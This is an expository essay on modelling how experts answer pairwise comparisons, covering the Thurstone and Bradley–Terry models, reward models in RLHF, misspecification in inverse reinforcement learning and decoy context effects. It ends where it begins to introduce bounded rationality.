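# Modelling how experts answer pairwise comparisons: computational rationality as a source of response likelihoods

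## Pairwise comparisons and what they reveal about an expert's preferences

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make. It is most useful where people recognise good work but cannot put their standard into words. For example, planning software might offer a chemist several synthesis routes, which are sequences of reactions that turn available starting materials into the molecule the chemist needs. One route uses cheap reactants but passes through an unstable intermediate, while another costs more but rarely fails. The chemist cannot write down a formula that scores every possible route, but can say which of these two is better.

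*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses route planning as one of its test cases and describes chemists' preferences over routes as trade-offs between several objectives, shaped by personal experience and company policy. Drug discovery has the same difficulty one step earlier, when chemists decide which molecules deserve further work. Chemists have tried to capture their intuition about this in rules and simple desirability scores, but these leave much of it out. So Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, asked 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis to choose between pairs of molecules, and collected more than 5,000 answers.

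### Why ask for a comparison and not a score

A score from 0 to 100 can carry more information than a choice between two options, which carries at most one bit. But people use scales differently, and one person's 7 may be another's 5. *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, a meta-analysis of studies in psychology and education, gives this as a reason for asking people to compare. Choung and colleagues suspected that a related problem, anchoring, had affected earlier studies in which chemists rated molecules on a numbered scale. Anchoring is the tendency to judge against whatever reference value a person has in mind.

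In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) recruited 100 crowd workers for each of seven tasks, such as judging the area of a circle, the age of a person in a photograph or the relevance of a search result. They randomly assigned workers either to give numbers or to compare pairs, then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had received the higher number. If people compared items by scoring each one in their heads and subtracting, the two groups should have made errors about equally often. Instead, the workers who compared pairs made fewer errors in six of the seven tasks. For circles, their error rate was 6%, against 17% for those who gave numbers. The exception was rating advertising tag-lines, where the rates were 44% for comparing and 42% for scoring. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks; for ages,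 the median time was 31 seconds, against 70 for scoring. The study tested crowd workers on small tasks rather than experts on hard ones, and two of the tasks had no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement among workers. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a score contains all the information in a comparison.

Comparisons also have drawbacks. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) note that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so 100 routes make 4,950 pairs, and an observer would learn little from many of them. They also note that ratings can be easier to collect than comparisons. This is compatible with the timings above because Goldberger and Rudi have in mind a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single item, whereas Shah and colleagues made their workers produce a number. For a first rough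 sorting, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings may well be better than comparisons.

Research on written arguments raises a further objection. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* notes that a comparison forces raters to collapse many dimensions of quality into one binary choice. This is a loss for someone who wants a separate mark on each dimension, but closer to an advantage for someone who wants to know how an expert trades one dimension against another, because the answer reflects that trade-off. The trade-off then has to be inferred from the expert's answers.

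### From answers to preferences

A *query* shows a person two or more options and asks which one the person prefers; a *pairwise comparison* is a query with two options. An *attribute* is a measured property of an option, such as the cost of a route's reactants or its expected success rate. The *latent utility* is the function that gives each option its value to the person. It is latent because nobody can observe it directly, and the chemist cannot recite it either. Often it is a weighted sum,

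u(A) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the attribute values of option A. The *utility weights* w₁, w₂ and so on determine how much each attribute counts. They are the unknowns. An observer, for instance a route-planning program, has a record of the options and the answers, and has to work out the weights from that.

To do so it needs a *response model*: the probability p(y | x, w, θ) that the person gives answer y when the options are x, the weights are w and the *choice parameters* are θ. The choice parameters describe how the person chooses, for example how noisily, and not what the person wants. A response model runs from preferences to answers. Bayes' rule turns it round. After m answers,

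p(w, θ | data) ∝ p(w) p(θ) ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w, θ), with i running from 1 to m.

The left side is the posterior, the observer's belief about the weights and choice parameters after seeing the answers. On the right, p(w) and p(θ) are the priors, the beliefs before any answer, and the product has one factor per answer. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the right side by a constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The product form assumes that, given w and θ, each answer depends only on the options in its query, not on earlier answers.

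The answers y₁ to yₘ appear in only one place in this formula, inside the response model. Suppose the observer holds θ fixed and weighs one candidate set of weights, w, against another, w′. The ratio of their posterior probabilities is

[p(w) / p(w′)] × ∏ [p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w, θ) / p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w′, θ)].

The chemist's answers affect the ratio only through the second bracket. If the response model gives an answer the same probability under w and w′, that answer doesn't change the ratio. Two observers with the same priors and the same answers will reach different conclusions about the chemist if they use different response models.

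An expert may answer the same comparison differently the second time, so a response model has to give each answer a probability. Choung and colleagues showed some pairs to the same chemists twice. One chemist repeated every earlier choice, while the least consistent repeated about 79% of them. Some of this variation comes from close calls.

### The two standard response models

The older of the two comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone started from the same observation, that an observer judges one pair differently on different occasions. He had in mind lifted weights, shades of grey and specimens of handwriting. Each time a person looks at a specimen, he proposed, it produces an inner impression of its quality, and the impression fluctuates. (He declined to say whether the process behind it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical.) The person picks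 whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. With impressions that follow a normal distribution around the specimen's scale value S, the law reads

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two impressions and r is the correlation between them. The quantity x₁₂ is the observed share of judgments in favour of the first specimen, converted to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Case V, the simplest of the simplified cases Thurstone listed, sets r to zero and both standard deviations to σ, so the square root becomes √2 σ.

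Thurstone used the law to work back from shares of judgments to distances on a scale. Solved for the probability, and with utilities in place of scale values, Case V is a response model:

p(A over B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 σ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. The √2 is there because two independent errors of size σ combine into an error of √2 σ in the difference.

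The second model is the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

p(A over B) = exp(βu(A)) / [exp(βu(A)) + exp(βu(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

The right-hand form is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve very similar to Φ. The parameter β, called the inverse temperature, controls how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the option with higher utility approaches 1. With more than two options, the denominator gains one term for each additional option.

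Researchers in AI alignment call the same formula *Boltzmann rationality*, after the Boltzmann distribution in statistical mechanics. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write the probability of a choice as proportional to the exponential of β times its expected utility. Researchers use the formula to interpret people's actions, and have extended it to the options people say they prefer.

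The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models both follow from a *random utility model*, in which a person adds a random error to each option's utility and picks the option with the larger total. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, sort the standard models by the shape of that error. Normal errors give Thurstone's formula, and errors from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, give the Bradley–Terry formula.

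### One answer, worked through

Suppose there are two attributes, low cost and reliability, each scored from 0 to 1. Route A scores 1.0 on low cost and 0.5 on reliability, and Route B scores 0.5 on low cost and 1.0 on reliability. The observer considers only two hypotheses: the chemist cares only about cost (weights 1 and 0) or only about reliability (weights 0 and 1). Under the first hypothesis, A has a utility of 1.0 and B has a utility of 0.5. Under the second, these utilities are swapped.

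At β = 1, the Bradley–Terry probability that a cost-minded chemist picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 0.62. At β = 5, it is 1 / (1 + exp(−2.5)), or 0.92. A reliability-minded chemist picks A with probability 0.38 at β = 1 and 0.08 at β = 5. The table shows the observer's belief in the cost hypothesis after the chemist picks A, first for an even prior and then for a prior of 20%.

| β | Probability of picking A if cost counts | Probability of picking A if reliability counts | Belief in cost, starting from 50% | Belief in cost, starting from 20% |
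|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 62% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 92% | 75% |

The same answer shifts one observer's opinion slightly and reverses the other's. It multiplies the odds of the cost hypothesis by exp(0.5), about 1.6, when β = 1 and by exp(2.5), about 12, when β = 5. Five such answers at β = 1 change the odds as much as one at β = 5.

A wrong β can therefore make an observer confident in the wrong preference. If the chemist cares about cost and answers with β = 1, there is a 38% chance that the first answer will be B. After seeing B, an observer that assumes β = 5 and starts from an even prior would be 92% sure that the chemist cares about reliability instead.

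Thurstone's model gives similar numbers. The probability that the cost-minded chemist picks A is Φ(0.5/1.414), or 0.64, when σ = 1, and 0.92 when σ is about 0.25.

### Only the difference counts

Both models assume that the probability of an answer depends on the two utilities only through their difference. Shah and colleagues write the family of such models as p(A over B) = F((u(A) − u(B))/σ), where F is an increasing function with F(t) = 1 − F(−t), so the order of the two options on the page makes no difference. The model is Thurstone's if F is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, with the √2 absorbed into σ, and Bradley and Terry's if F is the logistic function.

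Adding the same amount to every utility therefore leaves the predicted answer probabilities unchanged. Utilities of 1.0 and 0.5 give the same predictions as 7.0 and 6.5, so an observer cannot tell from any number of comparisons whether the chemist thinks both routes are excellent or both are poor. The predictions also do not depend on which attributes produce the difference. Route A may be ahead by 0.5 on one attribute and level on all the others, or it may gain 3.0 from its low cost and lose 2.5 through poor reliability. Each model predicts the same answer probabilities in both cases, although the second looks like the harder decision. Psychologists have recorded cases in which people do not answer this way.

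The assumption also makes the models easy to fit. With a weighted-sum utility, u(A) − u(B) is the weighted sum of the differences between A's and B's attributes, so estimating the weights under Bradley–Terry amounts to a logistic regression.

### Where these models are in use

Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry have been used for decades in marketing, chess rankings and educational research. Choung and colleagues used the logistic form with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. The network computes a score for each molecule, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a chemist prefers one molecule to the other. Its accuracy on pairs outside its training data, on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.6 with 1,000 answers to above 0.74 with 5,000, and was still improving when the data ran out.

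The largest current application is the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a *reward model*, a network that gives any response a numerical score r, and use the score to adjust the language model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, the most common training objective for reward models is based on Bradley–Terry. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

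−log σ( r(preferred response) − r(rejected response) )

where σ now stands for the logistic function and not for a standard deviation. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r as the utility and β set to 1. Fixing β costs nothing here, since the network can stretch or shrink its own scores.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of pairwise comparisons. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. The user preferred the second answer. Liu and colleagues call it a standard assumption that the probability of such a preference depends only on the difference in latent reward between the two answers. They say comparisons are collected because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write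 an ideal one.

The reward model can still be a weighted sum of attributes. In the linear version that Liu and colleagues describe, the attributes are the numbers that the language model uses internally to represent a prompt and a response. LLaMA 7B, a small open model, uses 4,096 of them, and training finds a weight for each. Unlike the cost or reliability of a synthesis route, these attributes have no names.

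## Deciding how much of the person to model

A chemist who works with route-planning software answers its queries, but she also reads papers, scrolls past some routes and lingers over others, postpones decisions, and sometimes orders the wrong reactant. A *user model* describes how a person produces the behaviour that a system observes, and in principle it could cover all of this. A response model is a user model that covers only the answers, which is usually enough for learning w.

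### The case for modelling only the answers

The answers enter the posterior only through the response model, so the observer needs only p(y | x, w, θ) for the queries it has asked. A complete model of the chemist would give the joint probability p(y, z | x, w, θ) of her answer y and everything else she does, z. If the software records only y, it has to sum this probability over every possible z, which gives p(y | x, w, θ) again. Two complete models that assign the same probabilities to her answers therefore lead to the same posterior, even if their predictions about z differ.

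This makes modelling the rest of the expert's behaviour unnecessary only when nobody records it. If the software logs how long she hesitates before each answer, a model that ignores the log may discard evidence, and the observer may need more queries to reach the same certainty.

The designer also writes the queries, and so decides how many options appear, which attributes the chemist sees and in what order. The response model therefore only has to be accurate for that format. For example, the choice model of De Peuter and colleagues works only if every query has the same number of options. That would be a serious defect in a model of everyday decisions, but a program that writes its own queries can easily meet this requirement.

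A short, closed task also suits the laboratory, because researchers can repeat a query, change one attribute at a time, or add an option, and count how often each answer is chosen. In one dataset that De Peuter and colleagues used, participants ranked rental properties by value, and each gave between 530 and 1,060 responses. Collecting a comparable record of how one chemist plans her projects could take years.

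Skalse and Abate (2022) argue in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, except possibly in narrow domains, any model of human behaviour will realistically be misspecified, meaning that it will not fully match how people behave.

### What free behaviour demands

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what people want from their actions rather than from their answers to questions. Its counterpart to the latent utility is the *reward function*, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, show that this inference may have to account for a person's limited foresight as well as their preferences. In their example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest path, passes a doughnut shop near the end, and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along,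 she could have gone to another branch closer to where she started. Her path makes sense if she preferred the cafe and failed to foresee the temptation.

To model temptation, Evans and colleagues divide the utility of anything d steps in the future by 1 + kd, where k describes how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and steps of one day, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow (discounted values of 100 and 55), but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days (3.44 and 3.23). On day 30, the person switches and takes the $100. A "sophisticated" planner expects this switch, unlike a "naive" one, and may take a longer route to avoid passing the doughnut shop.

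The observer then has to infer Alice's utilities together with her impatience, her type of planning, her beliefs about which restaurants are open, and the noise in her actions. In one test, the person ate doughnuts twice and went to the vegetarian cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed that she did. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and could explain the cafe visit only as noise.

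The elaborate planning model produced a conclusion only slightly more certain than a coin toss, and that conclusion depended on whether the model included temptation. Modelling the answer to "would you rather eat at the cafe or the doughnut shop?" doesn't require a model of walking, and impatience should matter less when neither meal is within reach.

### Why answers alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

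Evans and colleagues could infer something about Alice's preferences because they had decided in advance what kinds of mistake she might make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without deciding this first. They model a person as a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all of the person's rationality and bias. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), but to make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows it perfectly.

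A chemist who always picks the cheaper of two routes might want low costs and pick the option she values most, want high costs and pick the option she values least, or have no preference and follow a fixed rule of choosing the cheaper route. These descriptions predict the same answer to every query, so more queries will not distinguish between them.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. So whatever a machine does based on its guess about the reward function, there is some reward function it cannot rule out under which it loses at least half as much value as it possibly could.

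Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and find that this preference doesn't help. Two changes of sign turn a chemist who seeks low costs into one who seeks high costs and always chooses badly, and they add almost nothing to the program. The fixed rule is among the simplest explanations, since it needs little beyond a description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than these.

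They conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, which no amount of observation can supply. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, assumes that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. Few would object to this assumption, but it doesn't come from the answers. The model's probabilities depend on β(u(A) − u(B)), which stays the same if β and all the weights change sign. Users of the model rule out the reversed version by requiring β to be positive.

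Narrowing the task does shrink the problem, because the planner now only has to turn weights into answer probabilities, and the designer can test particular suspicions by experiment. Suppose that each query lists low cost in the first column and reliability in the second, and let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between two routes on these attributes. One chemist is cost-minded, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and β = 5. Another is even-handed, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and β = 3, but whatever stands in the first column sways her by an extra 2 times the difference there. In the logistic formula, the quantity that determines the answer is

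- for the cost-minded chemist, 5(0.7d₁ + 0.3d₂) = 3.5d₁ + 1.5d₂
- for the even-handed chemist, 3(0.5d₁ + 0.5d₂) + 2d₁ = 3.5d₁ + 1.5d₂

As long as the column order is fixed, the cost-minded chemist and the even-handed one have the same answer probabilities for every possible pair of routes. If Route A is ahead by 0.5 on low cost and behind by 0.5 on reliability, both choose it 73% of the time. If the designer swaps the columns, the cost-minded chemist still chooses A 73% of the time, but the even-handed one chooses it only 27% of the time. An observer of free behaviour would have to wait for such a swap to happen by chance.

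But cost might have this extra influence wherever the software prints it, perhaps because years of company training have taught the even-handed chemist to look at the price first. Reordering the columns won't reveal this habit, and the designer has to decide whether it is part of what the chemist wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann mention computational rationality, the principle that people do as well as their cognitive limits allow, as a possible source of assumptions about the planner. They judge it extremely difficult to apply in practice, but they were considering human behaviour as a whole. A choice between two routes involves much less behaviour to model, and knowing the person's cognitive limits can rule out many of the planners that would otherwise fit the person's choices.

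### How errors in the model carry over to the weights

Any response model will be wrong to some degree, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred preferences. Most research on this concerns IRL, where the data are actions rather than answers.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with several kinds of irrationality. One observer was given the correct kind, and another always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. The wrong assumption did far more harm than any difference between kinds of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walked to a reward at the bottom of a grid because a second reward, at the top, was too far away to see. Under the Boltzmann assumption, this choice made sense only if the reward at the bottom was not much worse than the one at the top.

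That experiment used large errors. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied small ones and proved two contrasting results. The first applies when actions can vary continuously, as in steering. For any dataset, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose inferred preferences are badly wrong, with a squared error more than half of the largest possible. This is less alarming in practice because the construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, and a real person would have to depart from the model at just those actions. The construction also relies on a continuum of actions, whereas a pairwise comparison has two possible answers.

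The more hopeful result is an upper limit on the error. In the notation for weights, with ŵ for the inferred weights and w* for the true ones, it reads

E‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart. The number c measures how sharply the logarithm of the choice probability curves downwards as the weights move away from their best values. When the bound holds, halving the divergence halves the worst-case error, so improving the model is worthwhile.

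Hong and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player guides a spacecraft to a landing pad. Their simulated players underestimated randomness, undervalued the future or were still learning the game. In each case, when the observer's model of the player was only slightly wrong, the inferred reward was too. They then trained a network to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As Hong and colleagues moved the observer's model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the error in the inferred landing position fell. The evidence from real people is limited because it comes from one game and one network trained on everyone's play combined.

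The bound also requires the downward curve in every direction for every single observation, a condition that response models can easily fail. One comparison cannot meet it when there are two or more weights, because different weights can produce the same difference in utility and so the same answer probability. A varied set of comparisons can supply the missing curvature under Bradley–Terry. More realistic models may lack it even then, so the bound may not apply to them. De Peuter and colleagues report that the likelihood of their cognitive model lacks the required shape, and they fitted it from 25 different starting points in case the search settled on a poor solution.

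Skalse and Abate asked which errors in the observer's model of the person leave its conclusions intact, given unlimited data. If the observer assumes that people always act optimally, no errors do. Assuming Boltzmann rationality is more robust, because the observer still learns which actions are best as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the exact probabilities. To correctly rank all possible ways of behaving, however, the observer can be wrong only about β.

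For pairwise comparisons, this suggests that a Bradley–Terry observer with the wrong curve could still learn which of two routes the chemist prefers, but not how strongly she prefers it. The strength matters because the observer uses it to set the weights and then predict her view of routes she has never seen. The tolerance for a wrong β applies when data are unlimited, not when there is a single answer, as in the cost and reliability example.

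None of the standard IRL models is robust to a wrong assumption about how much people discount the future, though Skalse and Abate make an exception for settings where actions don't affect what happens next. A chemist working through a fixed list of queries is in such a setting, since the same query follows whichever route she picks. A response-only model therefore has the advantage that it doesn't need to get her discounting right. This advantage weakens if the software chooses each query based on her last answer and she knows it.

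### What the person is comparing

A response model can have the right curve and still apply it to the wrong quantity. In some forms of RLHF, people compare two short clips of behaviour, for example of a robot or a car. The usual assumption is that they prefer the clip with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge *regret* instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. In a task without chance events,

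regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)],

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given situation.

In one example from Knox and colleagues, the player loses one point per step until reaching a goal. Suppose two clips begin five steps from the goal, so V(start) is −5, and each lasts two steps. In one, the player moves closer and ends three steps away, which gives a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the other, the player moves away and ends seven steps away, which gives a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regret model, which puts the difference in regret into the logistic function, predicts that 98% of answers will favour the player who moved closer. In another of their examples, a car about to hit a wall has collected more reward than one that has just escaped with a scrape.

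Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers generated by regret determine a reward function with the right optimal behaviour. They also prove that partial return can fail, for instance when people answer without noise or when each clip shows only one step. In a grid-world game, regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did, and the reward functions learned with it led to behaviour that people's preferences favoured. The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best course of action when they see it, which Knox and colleagues note is less true of people with less expertise.

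Using regret means the response model must include planning again, because V depends on what could happen after the clip ends. The designer can often avoid this by showing finished options. Knox and colleagues point out that the two models agree when outcomes are certain and both clips start from the same situation and run to the end of the task. Two complete routes to the same molecule nearly meet these conditions, but a chemist who sees only the first three steps of each route will judge them partly by where they lead.

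### Predicting people without modelling their preferences

The opposite choice is to model far more of the person and learn the details from data. Binz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model, Centaur, on written records of psychology experiments to predict participants' choices across many different tasks.

Research on choices between gambles suggests that learned predictors can be very accurate. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) describe a series of studies in which the type of model that predicted best depended on the amount of data. In a 2015 competition with 90 pairs of gambles, models by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning. With 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning won. With more than 10,000 pairs, a theory-free neural network outperformed every existing psychological theory, although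 a mixture of classic theories matched it with much less data.

An accurate predictor of answers is still not a model of w, because its probability that the chemist will pick Route A includes the effect of her mistakes. If she tends to pick whatever is in the first column, a good predictor will reproduce that tendency, and so will software that recommends her most likely choice. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict each cigarette without identifying what that person values.

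*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that follows up the work on Occam's razor, explains why this is unusual. If two theories in physics make identical predictions for all possible data, an engineer can use either one with the same practical results. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but a machine acting for that person would behave differently under each. In the earlier example, it would look for cheap routes under one and expensive routes under the other.

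A model can predict people's answers better than another model yet be worse for inferring the judgements behind them. De Peuter and colleagues used answers from people who had said which of two voting districts looked more compact. The linear context logit, a Bradley–Terry variant whose weights shift with the options on show, predicted unseen answers better than their cognitive model, with an error of 3,305 against 3,371. They then ranked districts using each model's weights and compared the results with rankings that people had made separately. The linear context logit scored 0.286 and the cognitive model 0.622, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For this test they refitted both models with penalties on the choice parameters, a step they call essential for agreement with the rankings. The two tests therefore don't strictly compare the same fitted models, but the need for penalties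 suggests that the answers alone had left the weights too loosely determined.

A general predictor can still help build a response model. Ho and Griffiths describe a method that compares a simple, readable model with an opaque but accurate one and adds features to the simple model until it predicts about as well. Researchers applied it to more than 10 million judgments about whom a self-driving car should hit when a collision is unavoidable. For queries to chemists, the opaque model could show how much predictable behaviour the response model misses. The modeller would still have to decide whether each added feature belongs in w or in θ.

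### When a response model is too small

Çelikok, Murena and Kaski (2023), in *Modeling needs user modeling*, sort user models by how much reasoning is attributed to the person. At level 0 the person has no goal. At level 1 she has a goal but does not think of the AI as having one. At level 2 she realises that the AI is also pursuing a goal, and at level 3 she also realises that it will infer her goal from her actions. The response models described so far are at level 1.

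- Could the person gain by giving an answer that isn't her real preference? Çelikok and colleagues give the example of someone who clicks "like" on a video partly to influence what the site recommends next. A chemist might likewise choose a route she would never use because she wants to see more of that type. The model then needs her beliefs about what the software will do with her answer.

- Will she change during the session? The product in the posterior treats w and θ as fixed. But a chemist may discover from the options what is feasible and revise her priorities, which changes w, or she may get tired and careless, which changes θ. Çelikok and colleagues regard such changes as hard to predict, and one person's answers provide little data for tracking them. Short sessions reduce the problem, and repeated queries can help to detect it.

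- Does she see the options as the software does? If she thinks a reactant is expensive and its price fell last month, her answer concerns a route that isn't in the query. Listing the attribute values helps when there are only a few. It helps less with long texts, and De Peuter and colleagues say that applying their model directly to the answers of language models would ignore the work of reading and interpreting them.

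- Must the system also predict how she will react to advice? The weights may identify the best route for her without revealing whether she will accept it. Çelikok and colleagues argue that people accept a suggestion only if they consider it useful for their own goal, so an assistant needs a model of how its suggestions look to the person. In their example, a drug-design assistant with a level 2 model could draw a molecule in a way that shows the designer why a proposed change helps.

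## Deriving a response model from computational rationality

Suppose a chemist is equally likely to choose Route A or Route B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding a third route to the query lowers both probabilities but keeps them equal, because the ratio p(A)/p(B) is exp(β(u(A) − u(B))) whatever else the query contains. People often violate this prediction. A *context effect* is a change in someone's preference between two options caused by the other options available, and psychologists have studied three kinds closely.

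For example, suppose Route A scores 0.6 on low cost and 0.4 on reliability, Route B scores 0.4 and 0.6, and the chemist weighs the two attributes equally. The table shows three routes that a designer could add to the query, each of which tends to move people's choices towards A.

| Effect | Third route (low cost, reliability) | Position of the third route |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 0.55, 0.35 | Worse than A on both attributes, worse than B only on reliability |
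| Compromise | 0.80, 0.20 | More extreme than A, so that A becomes the middle option |
| Similarity | 0.41, 0.59 | Almost the same as B, so that it takes choices mainly from B |

Researchers call the third option a *decoy*. In attraction experiments, the option that beats the decoy on every attribute is the *target*, and the other is the *competitor*.

*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Wedell in which people chose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, each worth about $10 on average. They were also offered a third gamble, the decoy. It was either a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble in both probability and payoff, or a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second in both. In about 20% of cases, people switched gambles when the decoy changed, each time choosing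 the one that beat the decoy in both respects. A decoy that was no closer to one gamble than to the other had no such effect, so the presence of a third option alone did not cause the switch.

Tversky and Simonson observed the compromise effect when they offered people cameras. *Deviations of rational choice* reports that people who saw a low-priced and a medium-priced camera chose each about equally often. When a high-priced camera was added, about half chose the medium-priced one and a quarter chose each of the others. As an example of the similarity effect, if a showroom with one cheap car and one luxurious car adds another cheap car, buyers who want to save money split between the two cheap ones.

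### How strong the effects are

Most experiments test a few decoys that the researcher has picked. Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, tested decoys across the whole range of both attributes. Participants first guessed the monthly rent of 250 houses from photographs. They then saw three houses at a time, each with an asking rent, and ranked them from best to worst deal. Two of the houses offered the same value for money by the participant's own estimates, one cheap and modest, the other expensive and better. The third came from anywhere on a grid of ten levels of quality by ten levels of rent. (De Peuter and colleagues later tested their choice model on these rankings.)

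Among the 189 people in the analysis, attraction and compromise decoys shifted preferences between the two main houses by about 3 to 5%. The similarity effect was not statistically significant, and only 22% of participants showed all three effects in the expected direction. But people with a strong attraction effect tended to have a strong compromise effect (correlation 0.72) and a weak or reversed similarity effect (−0.46). A single pattern accounted for about 95% of the variation in the map, which suggests that the three effects have one cause.

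Other experiments have found larger shifts. In *The neural correlates of the decoy effect in decisions*, 16 people chose the target 57.3% of the time and the competitor 40.8%. Researchers also disagree about when the attraction effect occurs. Frederick, Lee and Baskin argued in 2014 that it appears only when people see the attributes as numbers. If they are right, the effect would matter less in shops, but it could still matter in software for chemists, which usually shows numbers.

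In most of these experiments the target and competitor were about equally good, so people swayed by a decoy lost little. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, varied the gap in expected value between the two. In their first experiment, 47 volunteers had five seconds to view three gambles, shown as grids of coloured squares. In some queries the target and competitor were equal, for instance a 68% chance of 25 points and a 20% chance of 85, each worth 17 on average. In others, one was worth 3, 6 or 9 points more. The attraction effect was detectable at gaps of 0 and 3 but not at 6 or 9.

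A second experiment, with 143 students and no time limit, used gaps of 0%, 20%, 100% and 300%. When people read the gambles as sentences, the decoy's effect fell steadily to about zero at 300%. With coloured grids it also shrank, but was still detectable at 300%. With rectangles, where the task was to find the largest area, the effect was only about 5% even at the smallest gaps. Several of the results at larger gaps depended on excluding people who often picked the decoy. The experiments still show that a decoy can lead people to choose the worse of two options when the difference is small, and does so less as the difference grows.

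### What this means for pairs

None of the three context effects can occur in a pairwise comparison, because each needs a third option. But explanations of these effects often imply that answers about pairs depend on more than the difference in utility.

The explanation that Dumbalska and colleagues favour is an example. In their model, people judge each attribute relative to the average of what is on offer. Leaving out two bias terms, an attribute value v contributes

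1 / (1 + exp(−(v − m)/s)),

where m is the average value among the options and s controls how gradual the curve is. With two options, m lies halfway between them. If they differ by d on an attribute, their contributions differ by tanh(d/4s), which grows in proportion to d when d is small and levels off at 1 when d is large.

With s = 0.25 and both weights set to 1, Route A has an advantage of 0.46 when it is ahead by 0.5 on one attribute and level on the other. Its advantage is only 0.008 when it is ahead by 3.0 on one attribute and behind by 2.5 on the other. Bradley–Terry predicts the same answers in both cases, but this model predicts a nearly even split in the second. So although researchers built the model for choices among three options, it can change what an observer should conclude from a choice between two.

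It describes the data well, but it doesn't explain why people would judge attributes this way or whether the resulting choices are mistakes, which an observer needs to know to learn w.

### Doing as well as one's limits allow

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* credits Herbert Simon with the idea that a theory of choice should include limits on thinking. In 1955 he proposed replacing the perfectly rational agent of economics with one that has only the information and computing power of a real organism. Forty years later, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made one version of this idea precise by defining a program as *bounded optimal* if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment.

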